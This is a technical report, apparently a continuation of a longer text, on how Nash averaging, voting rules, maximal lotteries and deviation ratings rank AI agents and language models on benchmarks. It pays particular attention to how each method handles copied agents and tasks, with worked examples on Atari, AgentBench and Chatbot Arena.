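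If the results are purely cyclic, meaning that every agent's log-odds average to zero, all agents get equal weights and a rating of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that equal weights occur only in this case.

Most real tables are somewhere between these two. Brandl shows that when there is a single equilibrium, the number of agents with positive weight is odd, so first place goes to one agent or to a tie of three, five or more. In tables of purely random results, every group with an odd number of members is equally likely to take first place. Half the agents would share first place on average, and among ten agents there would be a single winner only 2% of the time. A leaderboard with far fewer than half its agents in first place has a good deal of transitive structure.

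Benchmarks have the same two cases. If every score is an agent's skill minus a task's difficulty, the hardest task gets all the weight, and each agent's rating is its score on that task. If all agents have the same average and all tasks do too, all agents get equal weight, and so do all tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues state the conditions on agents and tasks separately, but both must hold together. For example, if one agent scores 70 and 30 on two tasks and another scores 60 and 40, both average 50. But the second task is harder for both agents, so it gets all the weight and the ratings are 30 and 40.

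Nash averaging also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a second copy of Z moved Y ahead of X on Elo. X beats everyone, so it gets all the weight. However many copies of Z there are, X rates 0 and both Y and Z rate −0.85, which is 147 Elo points lower. Y and Z tie because they lose equally often to X, the only opponent with any weight.

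## What a Nash average can hide

Y and Z have equal ratings even though Y beats Z 95% of the time. Larger tables can lose much more information in this way, and the ratings alone don't show how much is lost.

### A human tied for first on Atari

Balduzzi and colleagues tested their method by rating 20 agents on 54 Atari games, using scores from four published papers. Many of the agents were versions of DQN, a program that learned to play from the screen. The agents also included a human baseline and one that acted at random. After they rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, only five games had any weight.

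| game | weight | plain average of the 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 31.8% | 0.37 |
| Centipede | 28.7% | 0.15 |
| Private Eye | 21.5% | 0.08 |
| Asterix | 13.3% | 0.17 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4.7% | 0.07 |

Five agents, including the human, tied for first under Nash averaging with a rating of 0.354. The human came eighth by plain average, scoring 0.470 against the leader's 0.755. Balduzzi and colleagues suggested that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

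That was in 2018. Two years later, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first agent to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the full benchmark. Two of the strongest earlier agents had managed 51 and 52. An agent that beats the human on every game also has a higher weighted average, whatever the weights, so the human baseline couldn't share first place in a table that included Agent57. (Badia and colleagues note that the baseline may understate how well people can play.)

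The 2018 weights did point to a real weakness, though. Badia and colleagues list Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge among the games that are hard to explore, because an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first reward. Failing completely on these two games barely lowers an average over 54 games.

### Why so many agents tie and so few tasks count

The ties arise for the same reason as in games between agents. No agent's rating can exceed the game's value, v*, and the ratings of the agents in the equilibrium mixture average v*, so each must equal v*. The same reasoning applies to tasks, which is why all five Atari games had the same difficulty, −0.354.

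The five tied Atari agents were far from alike, with plain averages from 0.457 to 0.755.

The list of games is short for a similar reason. When a game has only one equilibrium, the number of tasks with weight equals the number of agents with weight. If k agents have weight, the task weights must satisfy k − 1 equations for those agents to tie, plus one more for the weights to add up to 1. If more than k tasks had weight, many sets of weights would satisfy these k equations, and the equilibrium wouldn't be unique. The same argument with agents and tasks swapped shows that the number of tasks with weight can't be less than k. So with 20 agents and a single equilibrium, at most 20 tasks can have weight, however many the table contains.

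Deleting the other 49 Atari games would leave every agent's rating unchanged. An agent could also improve on any of them without raising its rating, as long as it didn't set a new record and so change the rescaling. The 49 included hard games as well as easy ones. Asteroids got no weight even though it had the third-lowest plain average of all the games, while Double Dunk, which got the largest weight, was close to the middle. A game's weight depends on how well the agents in the equilibrium mixture do on it, and the random agent and the older programs were not in that mixture.

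### One impossible task

Suppose a benchmark reports raw accuracies, in per cent, and no agent can solve task 4.

| | task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | task 4 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| agent A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| agent B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| agent C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The task player puts all the weight on task 4, where every agent scores zero. All three agents therefore tie, although A is far ahead on every task that any of them can solve. Without task 4, all the weight would go to task 3, and the ratings would be 70, 40 and 10.

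The impossible task also distorts the ratings of the other tasks. Every mixture of agents now guarantees the same score, zero, so the entropy rule weights all agents equally, and a task's difficulty depends on its plain average score. Copying agent A then raises the average on task 1 from 60 to 67.5, as it would under plain averaging.

If C gets 1% on task 4 by a lucky guess, it scores at least 1% on every task, while A and B still get 0 on task 4. All the weight stays on task 4, so C ranks first alone, even though it is the worst agent on the other three tasks.

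Broken tasks have the same effect. If a faulty grading script rejects every answer to a task, its scores look the same as those of a very hard task. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that including every available task does no harm beyond the extra computing time. That is reasonable for easy tasks, which get little or no weight, but one broken task can decide the ranking.

### How rescaling changes the answer

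Rescaling limits this damage, but different ways of rescaling give different results. The table shows three versions of the example in which C gets 1% on task 4.

| scores used | task weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw accuracy | all on task 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| each task stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1/2 on task 4, 1/6 on each of the others | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| each task divided by its average score | 1/4 on task 4, 3/4 on task 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

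Stretching brings A level with C, but it also makes a one-point lead on task 4 count as much as a 60-point lead on any other task, and it turns the first three tasks into exact clones. If every agent scores zero on a task, stretching fails because it requires dividing by zero, and the evaluator has to drop the task.

Atari scores have to be adjusted before Nash averaging. Lanctot and colleagues considered eight agents on the same 54 games and found that using raw scores would put all the weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000, far lower than on any other game.

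Stretching scores to a common range also makes each agent's score depend on which other agents are in the table. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists scores on the game Alien for Agent57 and a successor, MEME. MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames of play and 83,683 after a billion, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion and 252,890 after 90 billion. If we treat the first three results as separate agents, the 200-million-frame MEME gets 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the fully trained Agent57 lowers that score to 0.15 and makes Alien look much harder for the other agents. Any new record can cause such a shift, but an exact copy of an agent can't, because it never changes the highest or lowest score.

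### Tasks count only through the agents entered

A new agent can change the other agents' ratings even without rescaling. In the example where everyone fails task 4, A, B and C tie at zero. Suppose an agent D enters that scores 40 on each of the first three tasks and 50 on task 4. The weights become 5/8 on task 3 and 3/8 on task 4. A and D now tie at 43.75, B gets 25 and C gets 6.25, although the results of A, B and C on the tasks have not changed.

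Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend using a diverse set of agents, because the method can distinguish two tasks only if the difference between them affects the scores of the agents in the table.

Lanctot and colleagues showed how strong the dependence can be by computing Nash averages for their eight Atari agents before and after adding a random agent and a human. The table lists their results alongside those of the 2018 study.

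| agents | games with weight | tied for first | rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, including human and random | Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix, Montezuma's Revenge | human and four programs | 0.354 |
| 8 programs | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | A3C, Dist-DQN, Rainbow, Duel | 0.389 |
| the same 8, human and random | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% | A3C, Dist-DQN, Rainbow, human | 0.425 |

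Ten games have weight in at least one of the three analyses, but none has weight in all three. Adding the human and the random agent replaced three of the four games and moved Duel out of first place. These changes probably reflect both the human's different strengths and the rescaling, since a random agent can lower the minimum score on a game. Boxing's result may also come from rescaling. Boxing had the second-highest plain average in the 2018 table, but removing the weakest agents stretches small gaps between the rest to fill the whole range.

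Lanctot and colleagues regard the results for the eight programs as counter-intuitive. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, outscored each of the other seven on a majority of games, and all nine voting rules the researchers tried put it first. Nash averaging used 4 of the 54 games and left Rainbow in a four-way tie.

They found a similar tie between language models on AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark that tests 25 models in eight environments. GPT-4 came first in every environment except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo at 0.889.

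### Should the hardest tasks decide?

Marris and colleagues find it unsatisfying to rate language models this way, because the hardest tasks decide the result. They want to compare models with each other on the tasks, and they propose a different game for that purpose. AgentBench illustrates their complaint. A company choosing between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo would have no reason to expect 86.5% of its work to be web shopping, and no opponent is sending it the requests that suit GPT-4 least.

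Balduzzi and colleagues concede much of this. They call Nash "a harsh master" and accept that an evaluator may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They also doubt that an adversarial choice of tasks is the best way to build automated curricula, which select training tasks for an agent. Their main defence is that nobody has to remove tasks or agents from the pool, and that easy tasks and weak agents don't bias the result.

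The ties are easier to defend than the weights. Marris and colleagues, whose method also produces ties, argue that if no model is best at everything, ranking the models more finely requires an assumption about which skills matter more. This argument fits the Atari result, where a human and several programs were good at different games. It's less convincing for GPT-4, because one environment out of eight cancelled its lead in the other seven.

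Worst-case weights make more sense when a real opponent chooses the tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues mention adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model fail, as one reason evaluation has become difficult. If a benchmark adds fifty weak attacks that every defence stops, the plain averages rise even though no defence has improved. A Nash average stays the same because an attacker would ignore the weak attacks.

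Even here, the evaluator has to check that the game matches the real situation. Suppose there are three defences and two kinds of attack.

| | stops attack P | stops attack Q | Nash average | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defence 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| defence 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| defence 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Nash average puts defence 3 last. That is right for a defender who can switch at random between the first two, since using defence 1 five times in twelve and defence 2 otherwise stops 55% of either attack. But if the defender has to install one defence and the attacker can find out which, defence 3 is the best choice. Each defence should then be rated by its lowest score. Copies of attacks or defences don't change that score either, and calculating it doesn't require an equilibrium. However, a single impossible task would still reduce every rating to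 zero.

### What to publish beside the ratings

A reader can detect most of these problems if the evaluator publishes the task weights along with the ratings. A weight close to 100% on one task suggests that the task is impossible, broken, or scored on an incompatible scale. It also helps to list tasks that narrowly missed getting any weight. In the 2018 Atari study, the equilibrium mixture of agents scored 0.354 on each of the five weighted games and 0.356 on Pitfall, so a tiny change in the scores could have given Pitfall some weight.

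Tied agents should share a rank. Solvers return rounded numbers, so sorting by the last decimal place would create a meaningless order. Liu and colleagues group models whose ratings differ by no more than 0.0001 and list each group alphabetically. Ma and colleagues identify a separate set of winners for each context, because the best model for one prompt may not be the best for another.

The evaluator should also state the rescaling formula, the highest and lowest scores on each task, and which agents set them. It's worth repeating the calculation with at least one other reasonable formula. If the leader changes, as in the example with task 4, readers need both results.

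Marris and colleagues also break each model's rating down by task, which shows why models tie. In a Nash average, each task contributes its weight multiplied by the model's score on that task. Here are the contributions in the three-task example from the start of the report.

| | from task 1 | from task 3 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent A | 62.03 | 23.03 | 85.06 |
| agent B | 59.24 | 25.76 | 85.00 |
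| agent C | 55.06 | 30.00 | 85.06 |

A and C reach the same total from different strengths. A also leads C by 19 points on task 2, which has no column here, but gets no credit for that lead.

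## Ranking agents by treating tasks as voters

Voting would give A credit for its lead on task 2, because every task gets a vote. Lanctot and colleagues call this approach Voting-as-Evaluation. Each task ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings into one. Only the order on each task matters, so a benchmark can mix accuracies, running times and game scores without rescaling any of them. An impossible task, which can take all the weight in a Nash average, has no influence here because all agents tie on it.

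The approach also works when agents play each other. Each game then counts as a voter that ranks only the agents who took part, so an Arena battle is a voter that ranks two agents.

### A weaker variant enters

Suppose five tasks rank agent A above agent B, and four rank B above A. B's developer enters B′, a slightly worse variant that finishes immediately below B on every task. No task ranks A between them, so B and B′ are clones in the voting sense, though not exact clones. Later, someone adds copies of two tasks on which B beats A.

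| | Borda points | Bradley-Terry scores | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, nine tasks | A 5, B 4 | A leads B by 39 | A wins 5–4 |
| B′ enters | B 13, A 10, B′ 4 | B leads A by 88 | A wins 5–4 |
| two tasks copied | B 17, A 10, B′ 6 | B leads A by 168 | B wins 6–5 |

On each task, the Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it. B′ ranks below B on all nine tasks but below A on only five, so adding B′ gives B nine more points and A five more.

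A Bradley-Terry fit puts B first for the same reason. If we split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, an agent's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins. When every pair counts equally, the fit ranks agents by total wins, which gives the Borda order. With B′ in the table, the fit predicts that A beats B 38% of the time, but A beats B on 56% of the tasks.

An exact copy of B would have left A ahead in this example. If B′ tied with B on every task and each got half a point for the tie, A would lead B by 10 to 8.5. But exact copies can change a Borda ranking when there are more agents. This happened in the earlier example, where agents were ranked by total wins and a second copy of Z moved Y ahead of X.

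Other rules compare agents in pairs. A beats both B and B′ by five tasks to four, so A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other agent head to head. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries, all described below, always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, so A stays first when B′ is added.

Copying the tasks changes the winner from A to B under all three rules, because B now beats A by 6 to 5 and B′ by 11 to 0. If copies of a single task make up more than half the suite, the best agent on that task wins. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately accept this so that evaluators can give important tasks more votes.

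### What the rules do with a cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose four tasks rank the agents A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2, and C beats A 5–4. The last column of the table shows what happens when C's developer enters three weaker variants that rank immediately below C on every task.

| rule | how it works | first place | with three variants of C |
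|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | one point for every agent below, on every task | A and B tie | C |
| Copeland | one point for every agent beaten head to head, half for a tie | all three tie | B and C tie |
| Kemeny | finds the order that agrees with the tasks on the most pairs | A | B |
| ranked pairs | accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A | A |
| Schulze | compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its weakest link | A | A |
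| maximal lottery | gives each agent a probability | A 5/9, C 3/9, B 1/9 | the same |

Ranked pairs accepts B over C and A over B, then skips C over A because it would create a cycle. Schulze ranks A above C because the weakest link in the chain from A through B to C is six tasks, more than the five that rank C above A.

Kemeny also starts with the order A, B, C, which goes against the 5–4 majority for C over A. Each added variant of C also beats A 5–4. With four versions of C, going against all four of these majorities creates more total disagreement than going against A's single win over B, so Kemeny moves B to the top and A to the bottom. Borda's result is even stranger, because adding worse versions of C moves C from last place to first.

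This agrees with Lanctot and colleagues' table of properties, which lists ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries as independent of clones, but not Borda, Copeland or Kemeny. Kemeny is also the slowest of the six to compute. A direct search checks every possible ranking, and 16 agents have about 21 trillion possible rankings.

The guarantee no longer applies if even one task ranks an outsider between C and one of its variants.

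### Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging

A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each agent. These probabilities form an equilibrium of the game used in Nash averaging between agents, but with majority margins instead of log-odds as payoffs. Agent i's margin over agent j is the number of tasks that rank i above j minus the number that rank j above i. No agent or mixture of agents has a positive expected margin against an agent drawn from the lottery. In the cycle above, A's expected margin is 3 × 1/9 − 1 × 3/9 = 0, and B's and C's are also zero.

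Nash averaging is more general because its payoffs can also depend on the size of a win. It rates agents by their results against the equilibrium, whereas voting theory uses the equilibrium probabilities themselves.

Ranking agents by those probabilities can be misleading. In the cycle, C's probability is three times B's, even though B beats C on seven of the nine tasks. An exact copy of an agent can also take some of the original's probability. Rating agents by their expected margin against the lottery avoids both problems, but then A, B and C all tie at zero.

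If the number of tasks is odd and no scores are tied, there is exactly one maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026) credit this result to Laffond and colleagues in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. The exception described earlier, in which copying an agent changes which equilibrium the entropy rule selects, then does not affect expected-margin ratings.

Brandl and Brandt also explain how clones in the voting sense differ from exact clones in the game. C and its variants have identical margins against A and B, but C beats each variant 9–0, so their payoffs differ. The lottery still handles these variants correctly because it satisfies composition consistency. Adding variants of an agent leaves every other agent's probability unchanged, and the agent and its variants divide its original share in the proportions they would get if only they were competing. C beats all its variants,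 so it keeps the whole 3/9.

The same reasoning extends to Nash averages between agents, where it covers more than exact copies. Suppose several variants of an agent get the same results against every outsider but not against each other. The original's weight can be divided among them according to an equilibrium of the smaller game between them. The group's total weight stays the same, so outsiders' ratings don't change, provided that the equilibrium is unique.

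### The case for using probabilities

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method select a winner, which is the purpose of most leaderboards. But under either method, an agent can win on each of two sets of tasks and still lose when an evaluator combines them.

Suppose a benchmark has two parts. In part one, four tasks rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. In part two, five tasks rank them A, C, B, four rank them C, B, A, and four rank them B, A, C. A wins part one, beating both B and C 4–3. Part two contains a cycle in which A beats C 9–4, C beats B 9–4 and B beats A 8–5. Ranked pairs and Schulze both rank A first in part two, because B's win over A is the weakest of the three. Yet over all 20 tasks B beats both A and C 11–9, so the same rules rank B first on the whole benchmark.

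This violates population consistency, which requires that if two sets of tasks choose the same outcome, the combined set must choose it too. Borda satisfies population consistency but isn't independent of clones. Maximal lotteries avoid the contradiction because in part two they give A and B probability 5/13 each and C 3/13, so the two parts don't choose the same outcome.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2016) that only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency. They also proved that no rule that names winners without assigning probabilities can satisfy both. Their proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extended it to elections with a definite number of voters. The theorem still needs background conditions, such as that duplicating the entire electorate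 does not change the result and that the supply of possible candidates is unlimited.

Tideman's clone protection is weaker than composition consistency, and combining it with population consistency doesn't single out maximal lotteries. Picking a task at random and choosing its best agent also satisfies both conditions. In the first nine-task example, this method chooses A with probability 5/9 with or without B′. However, it uses only first places, so an agent that comes second on every task is never chosen. Also requiring a Condorcet winner to win excludes this method and singles out maximal lotteries.

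The theorem also affects the choice of payoffs, because an evaluator who wants both population consistency and composition consistency has to use the plain margins. Brandl and Brandt note that cubing all the margins preserves composition consistency but destroys population consistency. Log-odds have the same drawback, because they too change the relative sizes of the margins.

Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by computing lotteries repeatedly. The agents with positive probability in the first lottery form the top level. They then remove those agents, compute a new lottery over the rest to find the next level, and so on. An agent's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability within its level.

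Clones can change these scores. In the eleven-task example, B scores 2 and A scores 1 before B′ enters. B′ then takes its own level between them, which raises B's score to 3 and moves A from second place to third. Exact copies can also change the scores, because a solver may give all the probability to one copy and leave the other for the next level. Merging identical agents before the calculation prevents this.

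### What the experiments found

Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on several existing sets of results. Their comparisons on Atari, AgentBench, Chatbot Arena and Diplomacy didn't add copies, so their evidence for clone protection is mathematical. The experiments show other effects of replacing scores with votes.

The eight programs finished in a different order on each of the 54 Atari games. The nine voting rules still produced nearly the same overall ranking, and in the main comparison only A3C moved relative to the others. A3C had the best score on 12 games, second to Rainbow's 19, so it came second under plurality voting, which counts only first places. It came fifth under Borda and Copeland.

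Adding the human baseline and the random agent left the order of the eight programs almost unchanged, although it had changed the Nash average considerably. The human baseline's rank varied much more across voting rules. It had the best score on 19 games and came first under plurality, ahead of Rainbow with 11, but it came sixth under Borda and seventh under all five rules based on pairwise majorities. Vote-splitting may explain part of the gap. Most of the programs were variants of DQN, so they probably split the top scores on games that suited DQN, while no other agent in the table was similar to the human.

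On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every rule, and repeated lotteries sorted the 25 models into 17 levels. The top six levels had one model each, and ChatGLM2 and text-bison-001 shared the seventh. Text-davinci-002, in sixth place, had almost the same overall benchmark score as text-bison-001 (1.46 against 1.39), but it won more environments than it lost against every model below it.

The Chatbot Arena data consisted of 33,000 conversations with 20 models, which the site released in July 2023. Applying the lottery repeatedly revealed a cycle among three weak models. GPT4All beat RWKV by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two. The lottery gave GPT4All a probability of 83% and the other two about 8% each. Lanctot and colleagues present this as an example of structure that other rules miss, but two-vote margins could easily be luck, since one voter switching from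 ChatGLM to GPT4All would have tied that pair.

These margins also depend on how often the site paired the models. A 55% win rate gives a margin of 10 votes after 100 battles and 100 votes after 1,000. To keep these differences in pairing frequency from affecting the lottery, an evaluator can divide each margin by the number of battles between the two models.

Another experiment covered 150 agents on 46 tasks in a simulated 3D world, with between one and 13 attempts at each task. The agents differed in architecture and training settings, as entries on a company's internal leaderboard often do, so some were probably near-duplicates. After 13 attempts, ranked pairs, Schulze and repeated lotteries all put the same agent first, while Borda put it seventh. The results don't show whether near-duplicates caused the difference.

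Lanctot and colleagues used Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances, to test whether the rankings predict new results. They took 31,049 online games among 52,958 people, ranked the players on about 90% of the games, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game the rankings put in the wrong order. Copeland did significantly better than Elo, and Borda significantly worse. Maximal lotteries were impractical because their margin table would have had about 2.8 billion entries (the paper prints 2.8 million).

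### Other voting systems for benchmarks

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) had already applied eight voting rules to language benchmarks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places when voting rules replaced score averaging.

They also measured how much rankings depend on which other systems are included. Starting with two random systems, they added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the existing order. The table gives the averages over 50 runs on GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

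| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| plain average | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

(Minimax favours the agent whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.)

The added systems weren't copies, but the zeros in the first row matter for clones too. Under voting, the relative ranking of two agents can depend on which other agents are included, which doesn't happen when averaging fixed scores. Clone-independent rules such as ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries remove part of that dependence, but *Vote'n'Rank* doesn't include those three. Minimax can fail clone independence when a strong agent enters as three variants that beat each other by large margins in a cycle. Each variant then has a bad defeat, so an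 agent that loses narrowly to all three can come first.

Rofin and colleagues offer a way to handle repeated tasks. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups, and each task's vote counts for one divided by the size of its group. In the eleven-task example, putting each copied task in a group with its original, and every other task in a group of its own, would restore A's 5–4 majority. Alternatively, the evaluator can hold a separate election within each group and count the result as a single ballot. Both methods work only if someone notices that the tasks belong together.

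Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), which Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, introduced, is a fast approximation to Kemeny. It gives every agent a rating θ and minimises

Σ N(a, b) × σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, N(a, b) is the number of votes that rank a above b, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry. The constant τ sets how sharp the curve is. A vote costs almost nothing if the ratings clearly agree with it and almost 1 if they clearly disagree, so the total is close to the number of disagreements that Kemeny minimises.

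The ratings that minimise this total always give a Condorcet winner the highest possible rating. To show how Elo differs, the paper uses two votes for the order A, B, C and three for C, A, B. C beats both rivals 3–2, but Elo puts A first because A has seven pairwise wins and C has six. B is also a clone of A, since it comes immediately after A in every vote, and without B, Elo would put C first.

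SCO has no comparable guarantee against clones when there is no Condorcet winner. The better it approximates Kemeny, the more closely it should reproduce Kemeny's mistakes, such as the switch from A to B when variants of C entered the cycle.

SCO's main strength is ranking agents from incomplete data. Lanctot and colleagues simulated four-player contests among 20 agents of known skill. When at least 59% of the pairs had never played each other, SCO's ranking was closest to the true order. Approval voting, Borda and maximal lotteries were the least accurate voting rules, especially when contests matched agents of similar skill. Their inaccuracy is a serious drawback for leaderboards where many pairs of models have no votes.

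On the Diplomacy data, the best version of SCO got 8.05 pairs per game wrong, while Elo and Copeland both got 8.34. A random order would average 10.5. Copeland's earlier advantage over Elo disappeared in this comparison, which used different test games in which every player also appeared in the training games.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses SCO to combine rankings of game-playing algorithms from 19 held-out games or 360 synthesized ones. Each game counts as one voter, so if many of the synthesized games resemble each other, the skills they share get more weight in the combined ranking. The order of algorithms within each game depends on AlphaRank, which divides a fixed total of probability among them. Copies of an algorithm would probably have to share its probability, which could lower their rank in each game before SCO combines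 the rankings.

### What rankings leave out

Marris and colleagues think the main disadvantage of voting methods is that they discard the size of each win. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 points on each of six tasks, and B beats A by 30 points on each of the other four. A wins the vote 6–4, although B's average is almost 12 points higher. If 0.1 points is within the noise of a single run, repeating the test could easily reverse the result. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) makes the same criticism of benchmarks for optimisation algorithms, where ranking turns every gap between neighbouring algorithms into a gap of 1.

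An evaluator can reduce the problem by treating differences below a threshold as ties. With a threshold of one point, B would win 4–0. But each task then needs a threshold suited to its scale, so the evaluator has to do part of the work that voting was supposed to avoid.

Discarding the size of wins can also be an advantage. In the earlier example, agent C's lucky guess gave it 1% on an otherwise impossible task, which put it first under Nash averaging of the raw scores. Under voting, that guess gives C only one vote, and A still beats C on the other three tasks.

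Voting is therefore most useful when scores on different tasks have no common scale. If the scores are comparable, such as the share of customer requests solved in each task, a weighted average takes into account how large each win is, and adding copies of an agent can't change the other agents' scores.

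## Rating models and prompts together in a three-player game

Voting rules can protect a leaderboard against copied agents, but copied tasks still change the result. Liu et al. argue that this protection isn't enough for a site like Arena, where anyone can submit prompts. Liu et al. and Marris et al. both rate models and prompts together in a three-player game. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks the prompt used to compare them.

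### The payoffs

A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the names of the two models and the vote, so it ignores which prompts each model wins. A three-player game keeps that information. Let T(m, t) be the score of model m on task t. If the players pick models m₁ and m₂ and task t, Marris and colleagues give them these payoffs:

first model player: T(m₁, t) − T(m₂, t)

second model player: T(m₂, t) − T(m₁, t)

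task player: |T(m₁, t) − T(m₂, t)|

The model players' payoffs cancel out, but the task player earns the same as whichever model player is winning. The total payoff is therefore positive whenever the two scores differ, so the game isn't zero-sum. The task player's best choice is a task that separates the two models, no matter which one scores higher.

Unlike in Nash averaging, a task that nobody can solve earns the task player nothing, because all the models score the same on it.

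### Too many equilibria

Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria of a three-player game can have different values, and a mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. Finding even one Nash equilibrium can also be very hard. In a game built from 500 prompts and 17 models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which nobody randomises. They also computed 128 approximate equilibria with randomisation, each giving the models different ratings.

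The maximum-entropy rule of Balduzzi and colleagues doesn't solve this, because copies can change which equilibrium it selects, as in the game of chicken. The rule counts each copy as a separate option when measuring how even a mix is. If a list contains A once and B four times, the most even mix gives each entry 1/5, so B gets 4/5 in total instead of 1/2. A method that starts from this mix and looks for a nearby equilibrium may reach a different one than it would without the copies.

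Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by computing ratings that don't require a choice of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues still choose one, but they do so using a version of entropy that counts copies as a single option.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues use coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class than Nash equilibria. These can be described using a referee who picks two models and a task at random from a published joint distribution and assigns one to each player. Before the referee picks, any player may commit to one fixed choice instead of the assignment. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average by committing. The referee can coordinate the players, for instance by assigning models that suit the task, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

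If σ is the referee's distribution, a player's average gain from committing to choice s is

gain(s) = Σ σ(a) × [payoff(s, the others' choices in a) − payoff(a)]

where the sum runs over every combination a of two models and a task. The deviation rating of a model or task is its gain under the strictest equilibrium, which is the one that makes committing as costly as possible. The calculation goes in rounds.

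1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain, over all choices of all players, as small as possible. This is a linear program.

2. Some gains equal this minimum in every optimal solution. Record each of them as the rating of that choice, and hold it fixed in later rounds.

3. Repeat with the remaining choices until every choice has a rating.

Each round settles at least one rating, so there are never more rounds than choices. The ratings are unique because each round's minimum is a single number, even if many distributions reach it. No rating is positive, because every finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no gain is above zero.

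With the payoffs above, the opponent's score cancels out of a model player's gain, which leaves

rating of m = average score of m on the referee's tasks − average score of the assigned models on those tasks

The second term is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' ratings equals the difference between their weighted average scores. This is also true in Nash averaging, but here the weights come from a different game.

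### A task copied eight times

Suppose model X solves task 1 and fails task 2, while model Y does the opposite. Somebody then adds eight copies of task 1.

| | task 1 | task 2 | average before | average after | deviation rating before | deviation rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| model Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The averages go from a tie to 0.9 against 0.1. An Elo fit would go from a tie to a 382-point lead for X, because X now wins 90% of the comparisons.

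The original two tasks both separate X from Y by exactly 1 point, so the task player never gains or loses by switching between them, whatever the referee does. The first round of the deviation rating calculation therefore ends with both tasks rated 0.

The second round determines the model choices. The referee picks each task half the time and assigns both model players the model that solves it, so they always tie. A player who commits to X still ties on task 1 but loses on task 2, for an average loss of 0.5. Committing to Y gives the same average loss. No other distribution would raise the smaller of these two losses above 0.5. If task 1 came up 90% of the time, for example, the average loss from committing to X would be only 0.1.

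If task 1 has nine versions, the referee can divide that task's half among them in any way without changing any of the gains or ratings.

In this example, a program that fixes every gain equal to the minimum can rate the models incorrectly. After the first round, the solver may return a distribution in which the models' gains happen to be zero too, and the program would then rate both models 0. It should fix only the gains whose constraints have nonzero dual variables, because those can't fall any further.

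### Why copies have no effect

Other exact copies work the same way. A copied task lets the referee pick new combinations, but each has the same effect on the gains as an old one, so the referee can't produce any new set of gains. The copy's own gain always equals the original's, so including it never changes the largest gain in any round. The same argument applies to a copied model.

Marris and colleagues also prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, a deviation rating is the Nash average minus the value of the game. In the three-task table that opened the report, where the value is 85.06, A and C would get 0 and B would get −0.06.

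Their proof assumes that it doesn't matter which equilibrium a method selects, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. The choice doesn't affect the ratings of agents with weight in an equilibrium, but it can affect the ratings of the others. In the earlier example where D and E tie, adding a copy of E moved G ahead of F under Nash averaging. Deviation ratings rate both F and G at −1.56 however many copies of E there are, because the second round divides the weight between D and E to make the higher of F's and G's ratings as low as possible. So the two methods agree when there is only one equilibrium, but when there are several, only deviation ratings are certain to be unaffected by copies.

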